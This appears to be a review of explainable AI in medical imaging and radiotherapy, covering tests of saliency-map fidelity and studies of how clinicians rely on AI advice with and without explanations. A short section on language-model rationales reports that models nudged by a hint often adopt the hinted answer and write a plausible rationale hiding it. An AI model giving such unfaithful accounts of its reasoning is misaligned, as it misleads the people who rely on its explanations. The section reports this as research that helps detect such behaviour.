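Adebayo and colleagues introduced another test in 2018. The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and makes a new map after each step. If the map still looks much the same once all the weights are random, it can't have been showing what the network had learned.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied the test to eight saliency methods on chest X-rays, using a similarity index to compare maps. A method passed if its map from the scrambled network differed from the original map at least as much as two randomly chosen patients' maps differed from each other. Five methods failed on images of pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and two failed on images of pneumonia, but Grad-CAM passed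 on both.

XRAI, the method that located disease best, failed on both. Its localisation score for pneumothorax was 0.224, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A single mask used for every patient, made by averaging outlines from earlier patients, scored 0.142, and a network trained to outline the pneumothorax scored 0.404. XRAI also gave the most similar maps when the researchers trained the same kind of network twice. This similarity isn't reassuring, because a method that depends little on the weights will naturally give similar maps for two networks with different weights.

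Failing this test is more informative than passing it. Grad-CAM passed because its map changed when the network's weights changed. The map therefore depends on the weights, but it could still misrepresent how the network used the image.

### Making small changes to the input

For the stability test, developers add noise to a scan, or shift or rotate it slightly, and compare the maps before and after. Lago and colleagues used 150 synthetic mammograms, half with a lesion at a known position. They lowered the simulated radiation dose and rotated the images, then rotated the maps back to compare them. The detector's accuracy stayed stable, but the similarity between maps fluctuated notably.

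The illustrated rotation was 50 degrees, which is not a small change. The result for radiation dose matters more in practice, because hospitals scan with different settings. But an unstable map may still be faithful. The network may have reached the same answer from different parts of the image, and a faithful map would show that. A developer can check this by running the deletion test on both versions of the scan.

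Lago and colleagues recommend checking stability first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and involving clinicians only if a method passes all three. This saves experts' time. However, the map that highlighted patient information in the background would fail on plausibility, and the developers might discard it before learning that it accurately described a faulty classifier. Testing fidelity before plausibility makes more sense if the aim is to find such faults.

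In radiotherapy, many studies of explainable AI favour interpretability and neglect fidelity. Studies of cancer imaging in general show the same imbalance. Of the 371 studies that Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed, 193 validated their explanations. More than half of these relied on experts or users alone, 38% mixed methods, and only 5.2% relied on quantitative measures alone. Experts can judge whether an explanation map is plausible by looking at it, but testing whether it is faithful to the model requires running the model again.

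### When two explanations disagree

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units how they would respond to such a disagreement. The participants saw a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's vital signs will set off the hospital's early warning system. Each of two scenarios showed a correct prediction and the top three factors according to each method. In one scenario, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that set off the alarm, but the second method did not list that sign. In the other, both methods listed the sign that set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

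The disagreement did not bother the clinicians much as long as the alerts were accurate. A senior doctor could think of many cases where different evidence had led to the same conclusion. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because staff would still have to find out what was wrong with the patient.

For this use, they had a good case. The alert prompts staff to examine the patient, and the examination would be much the same whichever factor came first. Two explanations can also disagree while both describe the model correctly. In the made-up toxicity model, the dose got 13 points and smoking got 7 because the baseline was a non-smoker on a low dose. If the baseline is a non-smoker on a high dose, the dose gets nothing and smoking gets 10, so the two charts rank the factors in opposite orders.

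However, every prediction in the scenarios was correct. Clinicians at a bedside don't yet know whether an alert is right, so they might use its explanation to spot a false alarm. If two explanation methods answer the same question differently, at least one is a poor guide for spotting false alarms. A doctor who chose the one that fitted what they already believed would be choosing on plausibility.

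It is unclear which method described the model better, because Rahman and colleagues count an explanation as more correct if it names the vital sign that set off the alarm. The model made its prediction before the alarm and may have picked up a different sign of the same decline, so the method that scored as less correct could have been the more faithful one.

The medical physicist has more reason to worry when explanation methods disagree. According to *Evaluation of an interpretable deep-learning model for the automated plan review*, a full plan review takes a lot of time and covers the diagnosis, prescription, planning and individual beam settings. If one method attributes a warning to the prescription and another to a beam setting, the physicist may check the wrong one first and, if in a hurry, stop there.

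### The argument from false reassurance

In 2021, two groups of critics, Ghassemi and colleagues and Babic and colleagues, argued against relying on after-the-fact explanations in medicine. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, set out their case and related criticisms before replying. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. An after-the-fact explanation approximates the model's calculation and does not reproduce it.
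2. A clinician with one patient cannot tell whether the approximation is good for that patient.
3. People find explanations reassuring even when these contain no information about the model.
4. An explanation can therefore make a clinician more confident in an output without giving any good reason for it.

Babic and colleagues call the resulting understanding "ersatz". Some evidence suggests that empty explanations reassure people. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which people reported similar levels of trust whether they received genuine explanations or ones without any real content. Self-reported trust doesn't show whether people would accept wrong advice, so researchers have to test that separately.

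Hatherley and colleagues accept that these explanations are approximations but argue that they can still be useful. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement. In a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin, explanations improved people's understanding of a model by helping them predict how its output would change when its input changed.

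The comparison with science is only partly convincing. A medical physicist can safely use a simplified dose calculation because physicists have measured where it is inaccurate, for instance in and around the lungs. A clinician seldom gets this kind of information about a saliency map.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) respond that the claim about individual patients applies mainly to images. A single pixel has no meaning of its own, so a highlighted kidney doesn't show that the network recognised a kidney. But an entry in a patient's record, such as a glucose level, has a clear meaning, so a clinician can reject a prediction if the explanation shows that the software treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless.

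The explanation lets the clinician judge whether the stated reason is a good one, but not whether it was the basis for the model's prediction. If the explanation method misrepresents that basis, the clinician may reject a sound prediction or accept a bad one.

A better answer is to test the explanation on the individual patient. The deletion test works on a single scan, so the software could remove the highlighted region and show how much the output changes. In the couch example, the oncologist would have seen the probability drop only from 92% to 88% and had reason to be suspicious. The result would still depend on how the software removed the tumour, but the clinician would no longer have to judge the map by how it looks. The argument from false reassurance therefore works against untested explanations, but less well against those tested this way.

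### The case for interpretable models

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that hospitals should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. She reasoned that an explanation matching everything the model computes would itself be the model, so nobody would need the original. Any separate explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere, and users who can't tell where could be misled when the stakes are high. Rudin also holds that interpretable models can often match the accuracy of black boxes.

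The weak step in Rudin's argument is treating an incomplete explanation as a wrong one. The statement "with a low lung dose, the model would have predicted 14%" is true of the made-up toxicity model, although it leaves out most of what the model does. The argument applies better to explanations that stand in for the whole model, such as a short formula fitted to a neural network's outputs. The formula's predictions will differ from the network's for some patients, and the user may not know which ones.

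Rudin's claim about accuracy has some support. Cinà and colleagues recommend a simple, transparent model whenever possible, and cite a stroke-prediction model that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score. With scans, though, transparency is more likely to reduce accuracy. If a transparent contouring model misplaced the edge of a tumour by a few more millimetres than a black box, the patient could be worse off, unless reviewers caught more errors because they understood the model.

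*Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that self-explaining methods, which build the explanation into the network, also need to be investigated for fidelity. Trainable attention weights are one example. Poolpol and colleagues tested attention weights from the last layer of their network and found a deletion area of 0.407, better than the random ranking's 0.512 but worse than Grad-CAM's 0.336. Part of the gap with Grad-CAM arose because attention weights don't refer to a particular diagnosis. Grad-CAM's area rose to 0.475 when the researchers averaged its maps over all three diagnoses.

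*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) describes a system that masks part of a medical image and predicts from what remains, so the mask is faithful to that prediction by construction. The researchers still had to test whether the mask also described the prediction from the unmasked image. The areas under its insertion and deletion curves were better than those of a standard method that covers parts of the image in turn, although the standard method's curves were steeper at the start. The masks also tended to include extra regions, so they may show a reviewer more of the image than the network needed.

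Neither argument rules out another use of imperfect explanations. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* describes how developers use them to find cases in which a model made the right decision for the wrong reason. Suppose a developer of the tumour detector looks at the maps before the display software hides the area outside the body, and sees colour on the couch in a few of them. The maps may be unreliable, but the developer can check by swapping the couches in some scans and running the network again. If the lead is false, the developer loses an afternoon. Cinà and colleagues add that developers can discard clinically implausible models in this way before anyone pays for a trial.

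A set of normal-looking maps is much weaker evidence that the model is sound. Hatherley and colleagues cite 2022 work by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that explanations can fail to reveal that a model relies on spurious patterns. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of more than 100 studies, similarly concludes that visualisations are valuable for exploration and debugging but insufficient for clinical deployment. A developer can follow up a suspicious map with an experiment, but a clinician who sees a reassuring map will probably move on to the next patient.

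### Rationales written by language models

Outside medicine, researchers have tested whether a language model's rationale reveals what led to its answer. They add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. Language models often switch to the hinted answer and write a plausible rationale that never mentions the hint.

*Evidence-Bound Reasoning* (2026) describes a system for predicting a molecular marker of glioblastoma (an aggressive brain tumour) from scans. The design assumes that an explanation's fluency is no evidence of its fidelity. The system links the statements in an explanation to stored pieces of evidence and records where the evidence came from. A program with fixed rules then checks the links, so a second language model doesn't have to judge the first.

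The researchers also tested the checker on artificial predictions of varying accuracy, made by adding noise to the true outcomes. Even when a prediction was wrong, the checker could still judge correctly whether the evidence supported a statement. A test of fidelity should do this, but a clinician could easily mistake a "verified" label on the explanation for a sign that the prediction is right.

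*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) proposes a system in which a language model runs explanation tools and drafts an account of another model's decision. The system tests each claim in the draft and labels it supported, contradicted or unresolved before the user sees the final version. The paper argues that a meaningful check must be able to contradict a claim, and that this requires querying the model that made the decision.

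A radiotherapy department could apply the same principle to plan review. Suppose a language model writes that the checking software flagged a plan because one beam had an unusual angle. The system could change the angle to a typical value, keep everything else the same and run the checking software again. If the software still flags the plan, the angle alone does not explain the flag, even if the physicist found the explanation plausible.

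## Relying on AI advice too much or too little

If such a test confirms that the beam angle caused the flag, the explanation is faithful. But it helps the patient only if the physicist then corrects a real error or dismisses a false alarm. Researchers study this step by giving people AI advice with and without explanations and recording what they do with it.

### Trust and reliance

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) distinguish trust from reliance in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Following earlier work on automation, they define trust as the attitude that an agent, here the AI, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is the extent to which the agent influences what that person does.

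Clinicians' trust in an AI system can differ from how much they rely on it. A radiographer may distrust the software's outline of the bladder but accept it anyway, because the bladder is filling and there is no time to redraw it. A colleague who trusts the same software may still correct it for a patient lying face down, knowing that it has swapped left and right before. Some researchers therefore measure trust and reliance separately. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, a simulated study of lung nodules, recorded what radiologists understood about the AI, how much they trusted it and whether they used its recommendations.

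Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and automation bias is its habitual form. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, so a department can't achieve it just by persuading staff to follow the software more or less often.

Deciding case by case whether to follow the AI is worthwhile only if people can recognise a pattern in its errors. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that if the errors were random, people would do best to always follow an AI that was more accurate than they were on average, and never follow one that was less accurate. An explanation can improve on that policy only by helping people recognise when the AI is likely to be wrong.

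### Counting good and bad decisions to follow advice

The simplest measure of reliance is how often a person's final decision agrees with the AI. But someone who agrees may have reached the same conclusion before seeing the advice, so Schemmer and colleagues record one judgement before the advice and another after it.

In a made-up example, a physicist judges whether each of 100 plans is acceptable, first alone and then with the AI's verdict.

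| First judgement | AI advice | Final judgement | Plans | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 58 | Agreement from the start |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Wrong advice rejected |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Right advice followed |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Agreement from the start |

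The physicist's final judgement agrees with the AI on 86 plans, but the physicist already agreed with it on 68 of them. The switching rate is therefore calculated from only the 32 plans on which they first disagreed. The physicist switched to the AI's judgement on 18 of these, or 56%, but this rate doesn't show whether switching was wise.

Schemmer and colleagues use two ratios to show this. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first judgements that the person corrects after right advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first judgements that the person keeps after wrong advice. For the physicist,

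$$\mathrm{RAIR} = \frac{12}{12+8} = 60\%, \qquad \mathrm{RSR} = \frac{6}{6+6} = 50\%$$

The physicist's accuracy rose from 70% to 76%. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would miss the six plans on which the physicist dropped a correct judgement to follow wrong advice. It might also miss that the AI alone was right about 78 plans.

The two ratios are most informative together. The physicist switched to right advice 60% of the time and to wrong advice 50% of the time, so they were only slightly able to tell right advice from wrong. If these switching rates were equal, RAIR and RSR would add up to 100%, and the physicist would be following some advice without being able to tell which was right.

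*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares several schemes for labelling how people rely on AI advice. When someone starts out wrong and switches to the AI's correct advice, this counts as appropriate reliance in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Over-reliance figures from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

Doses and measurements need a different measure, because people can move part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice is

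$$\mathrm{WoA} = \frac{\text{first estimate} - \text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate} - \text{advice}}$$

If a planner expects a mean heart dose of 10 Gy, the AI predicts that 6 Gy is achievable, and the planner settles on 7 Gy, the weight of advice is (10 − 7)/(10 − 6) = 0.75. The planner moved three quarters of the way to the AI's prediction. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means adopting the advice exactly. Negative values mean moving away from the advice, and values above 1 mean overshooting it. The weight is 0.75 whether or not 6 Gy is achievable, so it measures how much the advice influenced the planner, not whether the planner judged it well.

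Weight of advice and the two ratios can be calculated only when people record a judgement before seeing the AI's advice, which they rarely do in routine work. Someone reviewing an AI contour, for example, usually sees it before deciding where the line should go. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments. Asking for a first judgement may make people more reluctant to switch, in which case these experiments would underestimate over-reliance.

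### Whether radiotherapy staff distrust AI

Many papers that propose explainable AI say clinicians need it because they distrust black boxes. In 2023, Heising reported a survey of trust in AI among radiotherapy and radiology professionals. It was based on the theory that explanations increase users' trust by making them feel more in control. The 206 respondents found the survey through newsletters and word of mouth.

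In the first analyses, however, most respondents already seemed to trust AI highly, though they also welcomed interpretability. Heising called for caution because the analyses were incomplete. People who like AI are also probably more likely to answer such a survey. Still, the result fits the positive views of contouring software in Baeza and colleagues' interviews.

Heising and Ou (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Radiotherapy*, used a structural equation model to analyse a national survey of radiotherapy workers. The model, a set of linked regressions, estimated the associations among answers about explainability, perceived risk, perceived control, trust and actual use of AI. The abstract does not report how strong these associations were. Even strong associations would leave the direction of influence uncertain, since people may use software because they trust it or come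 to trust it by using it.

Little evidence supports the claim that radiotherapy staff need explanations because they distrust AI. If most of them already trust it, an explanation that only increases trust could make them check its output less. Staff may instead want explanations to help them find errors. For example, an oncologist can trust contouring software and still want help finding the one wrong contour in a set.

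### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Schemmer and colleagues tested their two ratios on 200 online workers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with advice from an AI. For half of the workers, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its advice. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them and participants saw plenty of wrong advice.

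| | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 29.6% | 71.9% |
| Advice with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% |

Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced under-reliance without significantly increasing over-reliance. Without explanations, people switched to right advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time, so they could barely tell the two apart and mostly kept their own answers. That is why their RSR was high, although Schemmer and colleagues read it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With highlighting, the rates were 39% and 31%. This suggests that the explanations helped a little, but the rise in RAIR was only borderline statistically significant.

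Later experiments outside medicine were less encouraging. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based on features. They also lowered RSR compared with no explanation, so people resisted wrong advice less often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If most advice is right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their appropriate reliance score.

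The clearest clinical test is a study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. It included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to MDedge, 226 of them received explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six descriptions came with AI predictions, and for three of these the researchers had deliberately biased the model to make systematic errors.

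PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that the clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI. The table shows percentage-point changes from that baseline, using figures from Healthcare Dive.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.0 |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased models, a difference that was not statistically significant. They added a similar 1.5 points with the standard model. If they had alerted users to the bias, they would have helped much more with the biased models.

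The University of Michigan, where Jabbour works, reports in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the explanations pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians don't need to understand neural networks to know that low bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, but the explanations did little to help them reject the advice.

The study did not involve real patients, and it compared accuracy across different cases, so neither of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios can be calculated from it. It is still strong evidence that showing clinicians a model's fault is not enough to protect them from it.

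### How far advice moves a dose or an estimate

Some clinical decisions have no agreed right answer. In sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, doctors vary widely in how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) they give. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured only how much AI advice influenced the dose.

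Eighty-six intensive care doctors were asked to prescribe both treatments for 16 patients described on a screen, the first four for practice. Each doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each: the patient's data alone, or the data plus the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with the five most important features.

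Seeing the AI's suggestion shifted the fluid rate doctors prescribed by an average of 90 ml per hour, compared with prescriptions based on the patient's data alone. The shift was 85 ml per hour when the suggestion came with an explanation. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted the rate by 70 ml per hour, which was not statistically significant. For the vasopressor, AI advice shifted the dose by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute, with or without an explanation. Increases and decreases both count as positive in these averages, so the averages include some ordinary variation between doctors.

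The system assigns each patient to one of 750 groups and suggests a dose for that group. The five features in the explanation were those that made the patient most typical of the group. They helped explain the grouping, but not why the dose was 90 ml rather than 50 ml, which is what a doctor was likely to ask. Several doctors also said the features didn't seem physiologically plausible.

This simple explanation did not make AI advice more influential overall, but it may still have been useful. It could have led doctors to follow good doses more closely and bad doses less closely, leaving the average shift unchanged. Without a right answer to compare the doses against, the researchers could not distinguish that from no effect at all.

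Nicolson and colleagues studied a task with a right answer, estimating the age of a fetus from a single ultrasound image of its head. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar did this for 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. In the second stage they also saw an AI model's estimate. In the third they saw both the estimate and an explanation, made up of heatmaps and parts of earlier images that the model had matched to the new one.

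| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The estimate clearly reduced errors. None of the further changes in the last column was statistically significant, and practice may explain some of them, because everyone completed the stages in the same order. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have done better by copying it. In the third stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. The participants normally work out fetal age from measurements and had no training in judging it by eye.

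In this study, appropriate reliance means moving towards the model's estimate when it is closer to the truth than one's own first estimate, and not moving towards it when it is further away. This avoids an arbitrary limit for a "correct" estimate, but it can count a good decision as a bad one. Suppose a fetus is 28 weeks old, a sonographer first estimates 30 weeks and the model estimates 24. If the sonographer then changes the estimate to 28 weeks, the answer is exactly right, but the definition counts this as over-reliance because the model's estimate was further from the truth than the first one.

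The averages also don't show how widely participants differed. With explanations, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Two clinicians reduced their average error by 7.1 days, while another's increased by 4.6 days. Age, experience and previous opinion of AI did not predict who would benefit, although a study of ten people could easily miss such a link.

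### Changing the format and the AI's reliability

The format of an explanation can change how much doctors trust a system without clearly changing their accuracy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 general practitioners 40 cases each of patients with lung lesions. A conversational AI suggested a diagnosis and explained it with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text, and the doctors then chose the final diagnosis from three options. The AI made more mistakes in half of the cases.

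| Explanation | Accuracy | Time per case | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 s | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 s | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 s | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 s | 4.17 |

The differences in trust were statistically significant. The differences in accuracy were not, though the scores were so high that there was little room for any. Trust also fell sharply, from 4.66 to 2.72, when the AI was less reliable, so the doctors noticed the change in quality, but their accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95.5%.

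The researchers found no sign that the effect of format on trust depended on the AI's reliability. Highlighted text may therefore have increased doctors' trust in the AI whether or not it was reliable. Every case came with an explanation and the doctors recorded no initial diagnosis, so the study can't show whether explanations helped them rely on the AI more appropriately.

### Why an explanation may fail as a warning

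People may treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, whatever its content. If so, they would follow both right and wrong advice more often. The results with example-based explanations fit this account, as does a 2022 experiment by Shafti and colleagues, which Nagendran and colleagues cite. Explanations in that experiment increased the AI's influence, but good explanations had no more effect than poor ones.

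The evidence that explanations work as a sign of competence is weaker among clinicians. If they had mainly done so in the JAMA study, they should have made the biased models more harmful, and they did not. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell slightly with explanations, from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, a change that could be due to chance. Even in the hotel review experiment, where people followed more of the correct advice when it came with explanations, average trust was almost the same with explanations (4.40 out of 7) as without them (4.45). If the explanations did work as a sign of competence, the effect did not show up in the trust questionnaire.

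Confirmation bias may also play a part, with clinicians accepting explanations that match their own reasoning and dismissing those that don't, regardless of whether the advice is right. The Maastricht thesis *From black box to white coat* warns that heatmaps may introduce cognitive bias and lead clinicians to wrong conclusions. One sonographer who could not understand the explanations went back to relying on their own skill, and their average error rose by 1.2 days. This evidence is only suggestive, because none of the four clinical experiments compared explanations that matched a clinician's reasoning with explanations that contradicted it.

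Clinicians may also pay little attention to explanations, partly for lack of time. In the sepsis experiment, doctors took an average of 79 seconds per patient with AI advice and 83 seconds when it came with an explanation. The sonographers took 17 and 20 seconds per image. Neither difference was statistically significant, which suggests that many participants only glanced at the explanations. Lack of time can't be the whole reason, because nobody was hurrying them. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that after many demanding decisions in a row, doctors may have settled on a quick rule for whether to use the explanation.

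The general practitioners did slow down when they had reason to doubt the AI. They took 88 seconds per case with the more reliable AI and 102 seconds with the less reliable one. With decision trees, the time rose from 79 to 107 seconds. Chu and colleagues think the doctors were checking the advice more carefully, but did not observe this directly.

Most AI contours in radiotherapy need few edits, so experience may give reviewers little reason to slow down for the rare one with a serious error. Of the proposed mechanisms, inattention fits the clinical data best, but an explanation can't help a reviewer who doesn't look at it. Some interfaces try to make reviewers stop and check, or direct them to uncertain regions.

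### What clinicians say helped

Researchers often ask clinicians whether they trust a system or find its explanations useful. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies. Of the 57 that explicitly measured trust, 41 used participants' own reports. Such reports could replace experiments if they predicted what people do.

Nagendran and colleagues found that doctors who rated the AI's explanations highly did not follow the explained advice more closely. On average, trainee doctors rated the explanations 2.2 out of 5 for usefulness, and senior doctors rated them 2.0. In contrast, Nicolson and colleagues found that clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to reduce their errors between the second and third stages of the study, with a correlation of −0.74 between helpfulness and change in error.

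These findings are compatible, because Nagendran and colleagues compared the usefulness of explanations with how closely people followed the AI, while Nicolson and colleagues compared it with whether they got closer to the truth. An explanation that leads someone to reject bad advice is useful, but it doesn't make them follow the AI more closely. The second finding is fragile, because it comes from ten people and the researchers tested many possible predictors. The clinician whose error rose most said it had been interesting to see how the AI reached its answer. Another said the explanations hadn't really influenced them, but their error fell by 2.8 days.

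Outside medicine, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice. Self-reported reliance therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation between people in how often they followed the advice. Reported reliance was higher among people who used the AI's explanations more often and lower among those who used the underlying evidence more often.

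Doctors' preferences are also an unreliable guide to which explanations help them. In a study by Chu and colleagues, eight of 22 doctors preferred highlighted text, more than chose any other format, and it also received the highest trust ratings. But they found it more mentally demanding than decision trees, and it did not make them measurably more accurate. Several said they chose it because it was familiar.

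Opinions and results can move in opposite directions. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, the clinicians' average agreement that they would be comfortable using such software in their own practice dropped from 4.3 out of 5 before the study to 3.5 afterwards, although their average error had fallen by more than a third. A department that had asked only for opinions would probably have judged the trial a failure.

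## Whether explanations make clinicians more accurate

Joint accuracy is how often a clinician makes the right final decision with AI advice. This is what matters to the patient, whatever the clinician thinks of the software. An explanation improves joint accuracy only if the clinician does better with explained advice than with the same advice unexplained.

Complementarity is a stricter standard, requiring the clinician and the AI together to be more accurate than either alone. The physicist in the made-up example did not meet this standard, judging 76 of 100 plans correctly with the AI's advice when the AI alone judged 78 correctly.

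Clinicians usually do better with AI advice than without it. Strong and colleagues found 87 studies that compared people working with and without AI in healthcare, and 76 of them reported positive outcomes. Complementarity, where the human and AI together outperform either one alone, is much less common. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from many fields that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. It tended to do better than the stronger of the two when that was the human, and worse when it was the AI. The losses occurred in tasks that involved making decisions, which is what clinicians use these tools for. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI has since become stronger,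 so complementarity is now harder to achieve if the pattern holds.

### How many errors the clinician has to catch

A short calculation shows why a strong AI is hard to improve on. Let $p$ be the probability that the AI is right. The clinician keeps a share $a$ of its right advice and corrects a share $c$ of its wrong advice, so joint accuracy is

$$pa + (1-p)c$$

The AI alone is right with probability $p$. The two together beat it if $pa + (1-p)c > p$, which rearranges to

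$$(1-p)\,c > p\,(1-a), \qquad\text{or}\qquad c > \frac{p(1-a)}{1-p}$$

To be more accurate than the AI, the clinician must correct its wrong answers more often than they overrule its right ones. The physicist corrected 6 of the AI's errors but overruled 8 of its right answers, and so judged two fewer plans correctly than the AI did.

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the clinician keeps 95% of its right advice. In 1,000 cases, the clinician rejects 45 of the 900 right answers, so must correct more than 45 of the 100 wrong ones ($c > 0.45$) to be more accurate than the AI alone. In the next table, $a$ stays at 0.95 and only the AI's accuracy changes.

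| AI accuracy | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 cases | AI errors per 1,000 cases | Share of errors to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 200 | More than 20% |
| 90% | 45 | 100 | More than 45% |
| 94% | 47 | 60 | More than 78% |
| 96% | 48 | 40 | Impossible |

Once the AI's accuracy passes about 95.2%, a clinician who overrules 5% of its right advice can't beat it even by catching every error.

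An explanation can raise joint accuracy by increasing either $a$ or $c$, but increasing $a$ helps more when the AI is usually right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, keeping one percentage point more of its right advice adds 0.9 points to joint accuracy, while correcting one point more of its wrong advice adds 0.1. An explanation that only persuades people to follow the AI will therefore do well in most experiments, although it doesn't help them catch the AI's errors and may hide those errors.

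The calculation assumes that $a$ and $c$ stay the same as the AI improves. They probably won't, because a better AI may make only the errors that people also find hard to see. It also assumes that every case has a right answer and that all mistakes are equally bad, which is unrealistic for contour review. Redrawing a good contour wastes a few minutes, whereas accepting a bad outline of the spinal cord could injure the patient. If accepting a wrong output is $w$ times as costly as rejecting a right one, the clinician only needs

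$$c > \frac{p(1-a)}{w(1-p)}$$

With $w = 10$, the required share in the 90% example falls from 45% to 4.5%. A reviewer who lowers plain accuracy may still protect patients, so failing to reach complementarity is a weak argument for removing the reviewer.

### What the explanation is compared with

Some studies compare clinicians working alone with clinicians who have both AI advice and an explanation. Any improvement is then the combined effect of the two, and most of it may come from the advice. To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers also have to measure how accurate clinicians are with advice alone.

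In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The AI looks for features that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of the lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. Its explanation names the features and outlines where it found them. This is about as close to a dermatologist's reasoning as current explanations get.

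In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues had 35 neurosurgeons grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans. The neurosurgeons worked first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a saliency map. Jin and Fatehi chose SmoothGrad to produce the map, for its fidelity to the model, after comparing 16 explanation methods by computer.

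| | Alone | With AI | With AI and explanation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians diagnosing melanoma | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 81% |
| Neurosurgeons grading gliomas | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% | 88.0% |

The melanoma figures are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on melanomas with the accuracy on moles. In both studies, the AI's prediction improved accuracy significantly, while the explanation added less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance. For the neurosurgeons, the prediction added about 45 correct readings out of 875, and the explanation added roughly 7 more. Some of these gains may be due to looking at the scans again, because everyone went through the conditions in the same order.

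In the melanoma study, the explanations did not make clinicians measurably more accurate, but they raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI by 18%. Clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often, in 79.5% of cases instead of 77.1%. When the AI was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, although that increase was not statistically significant.

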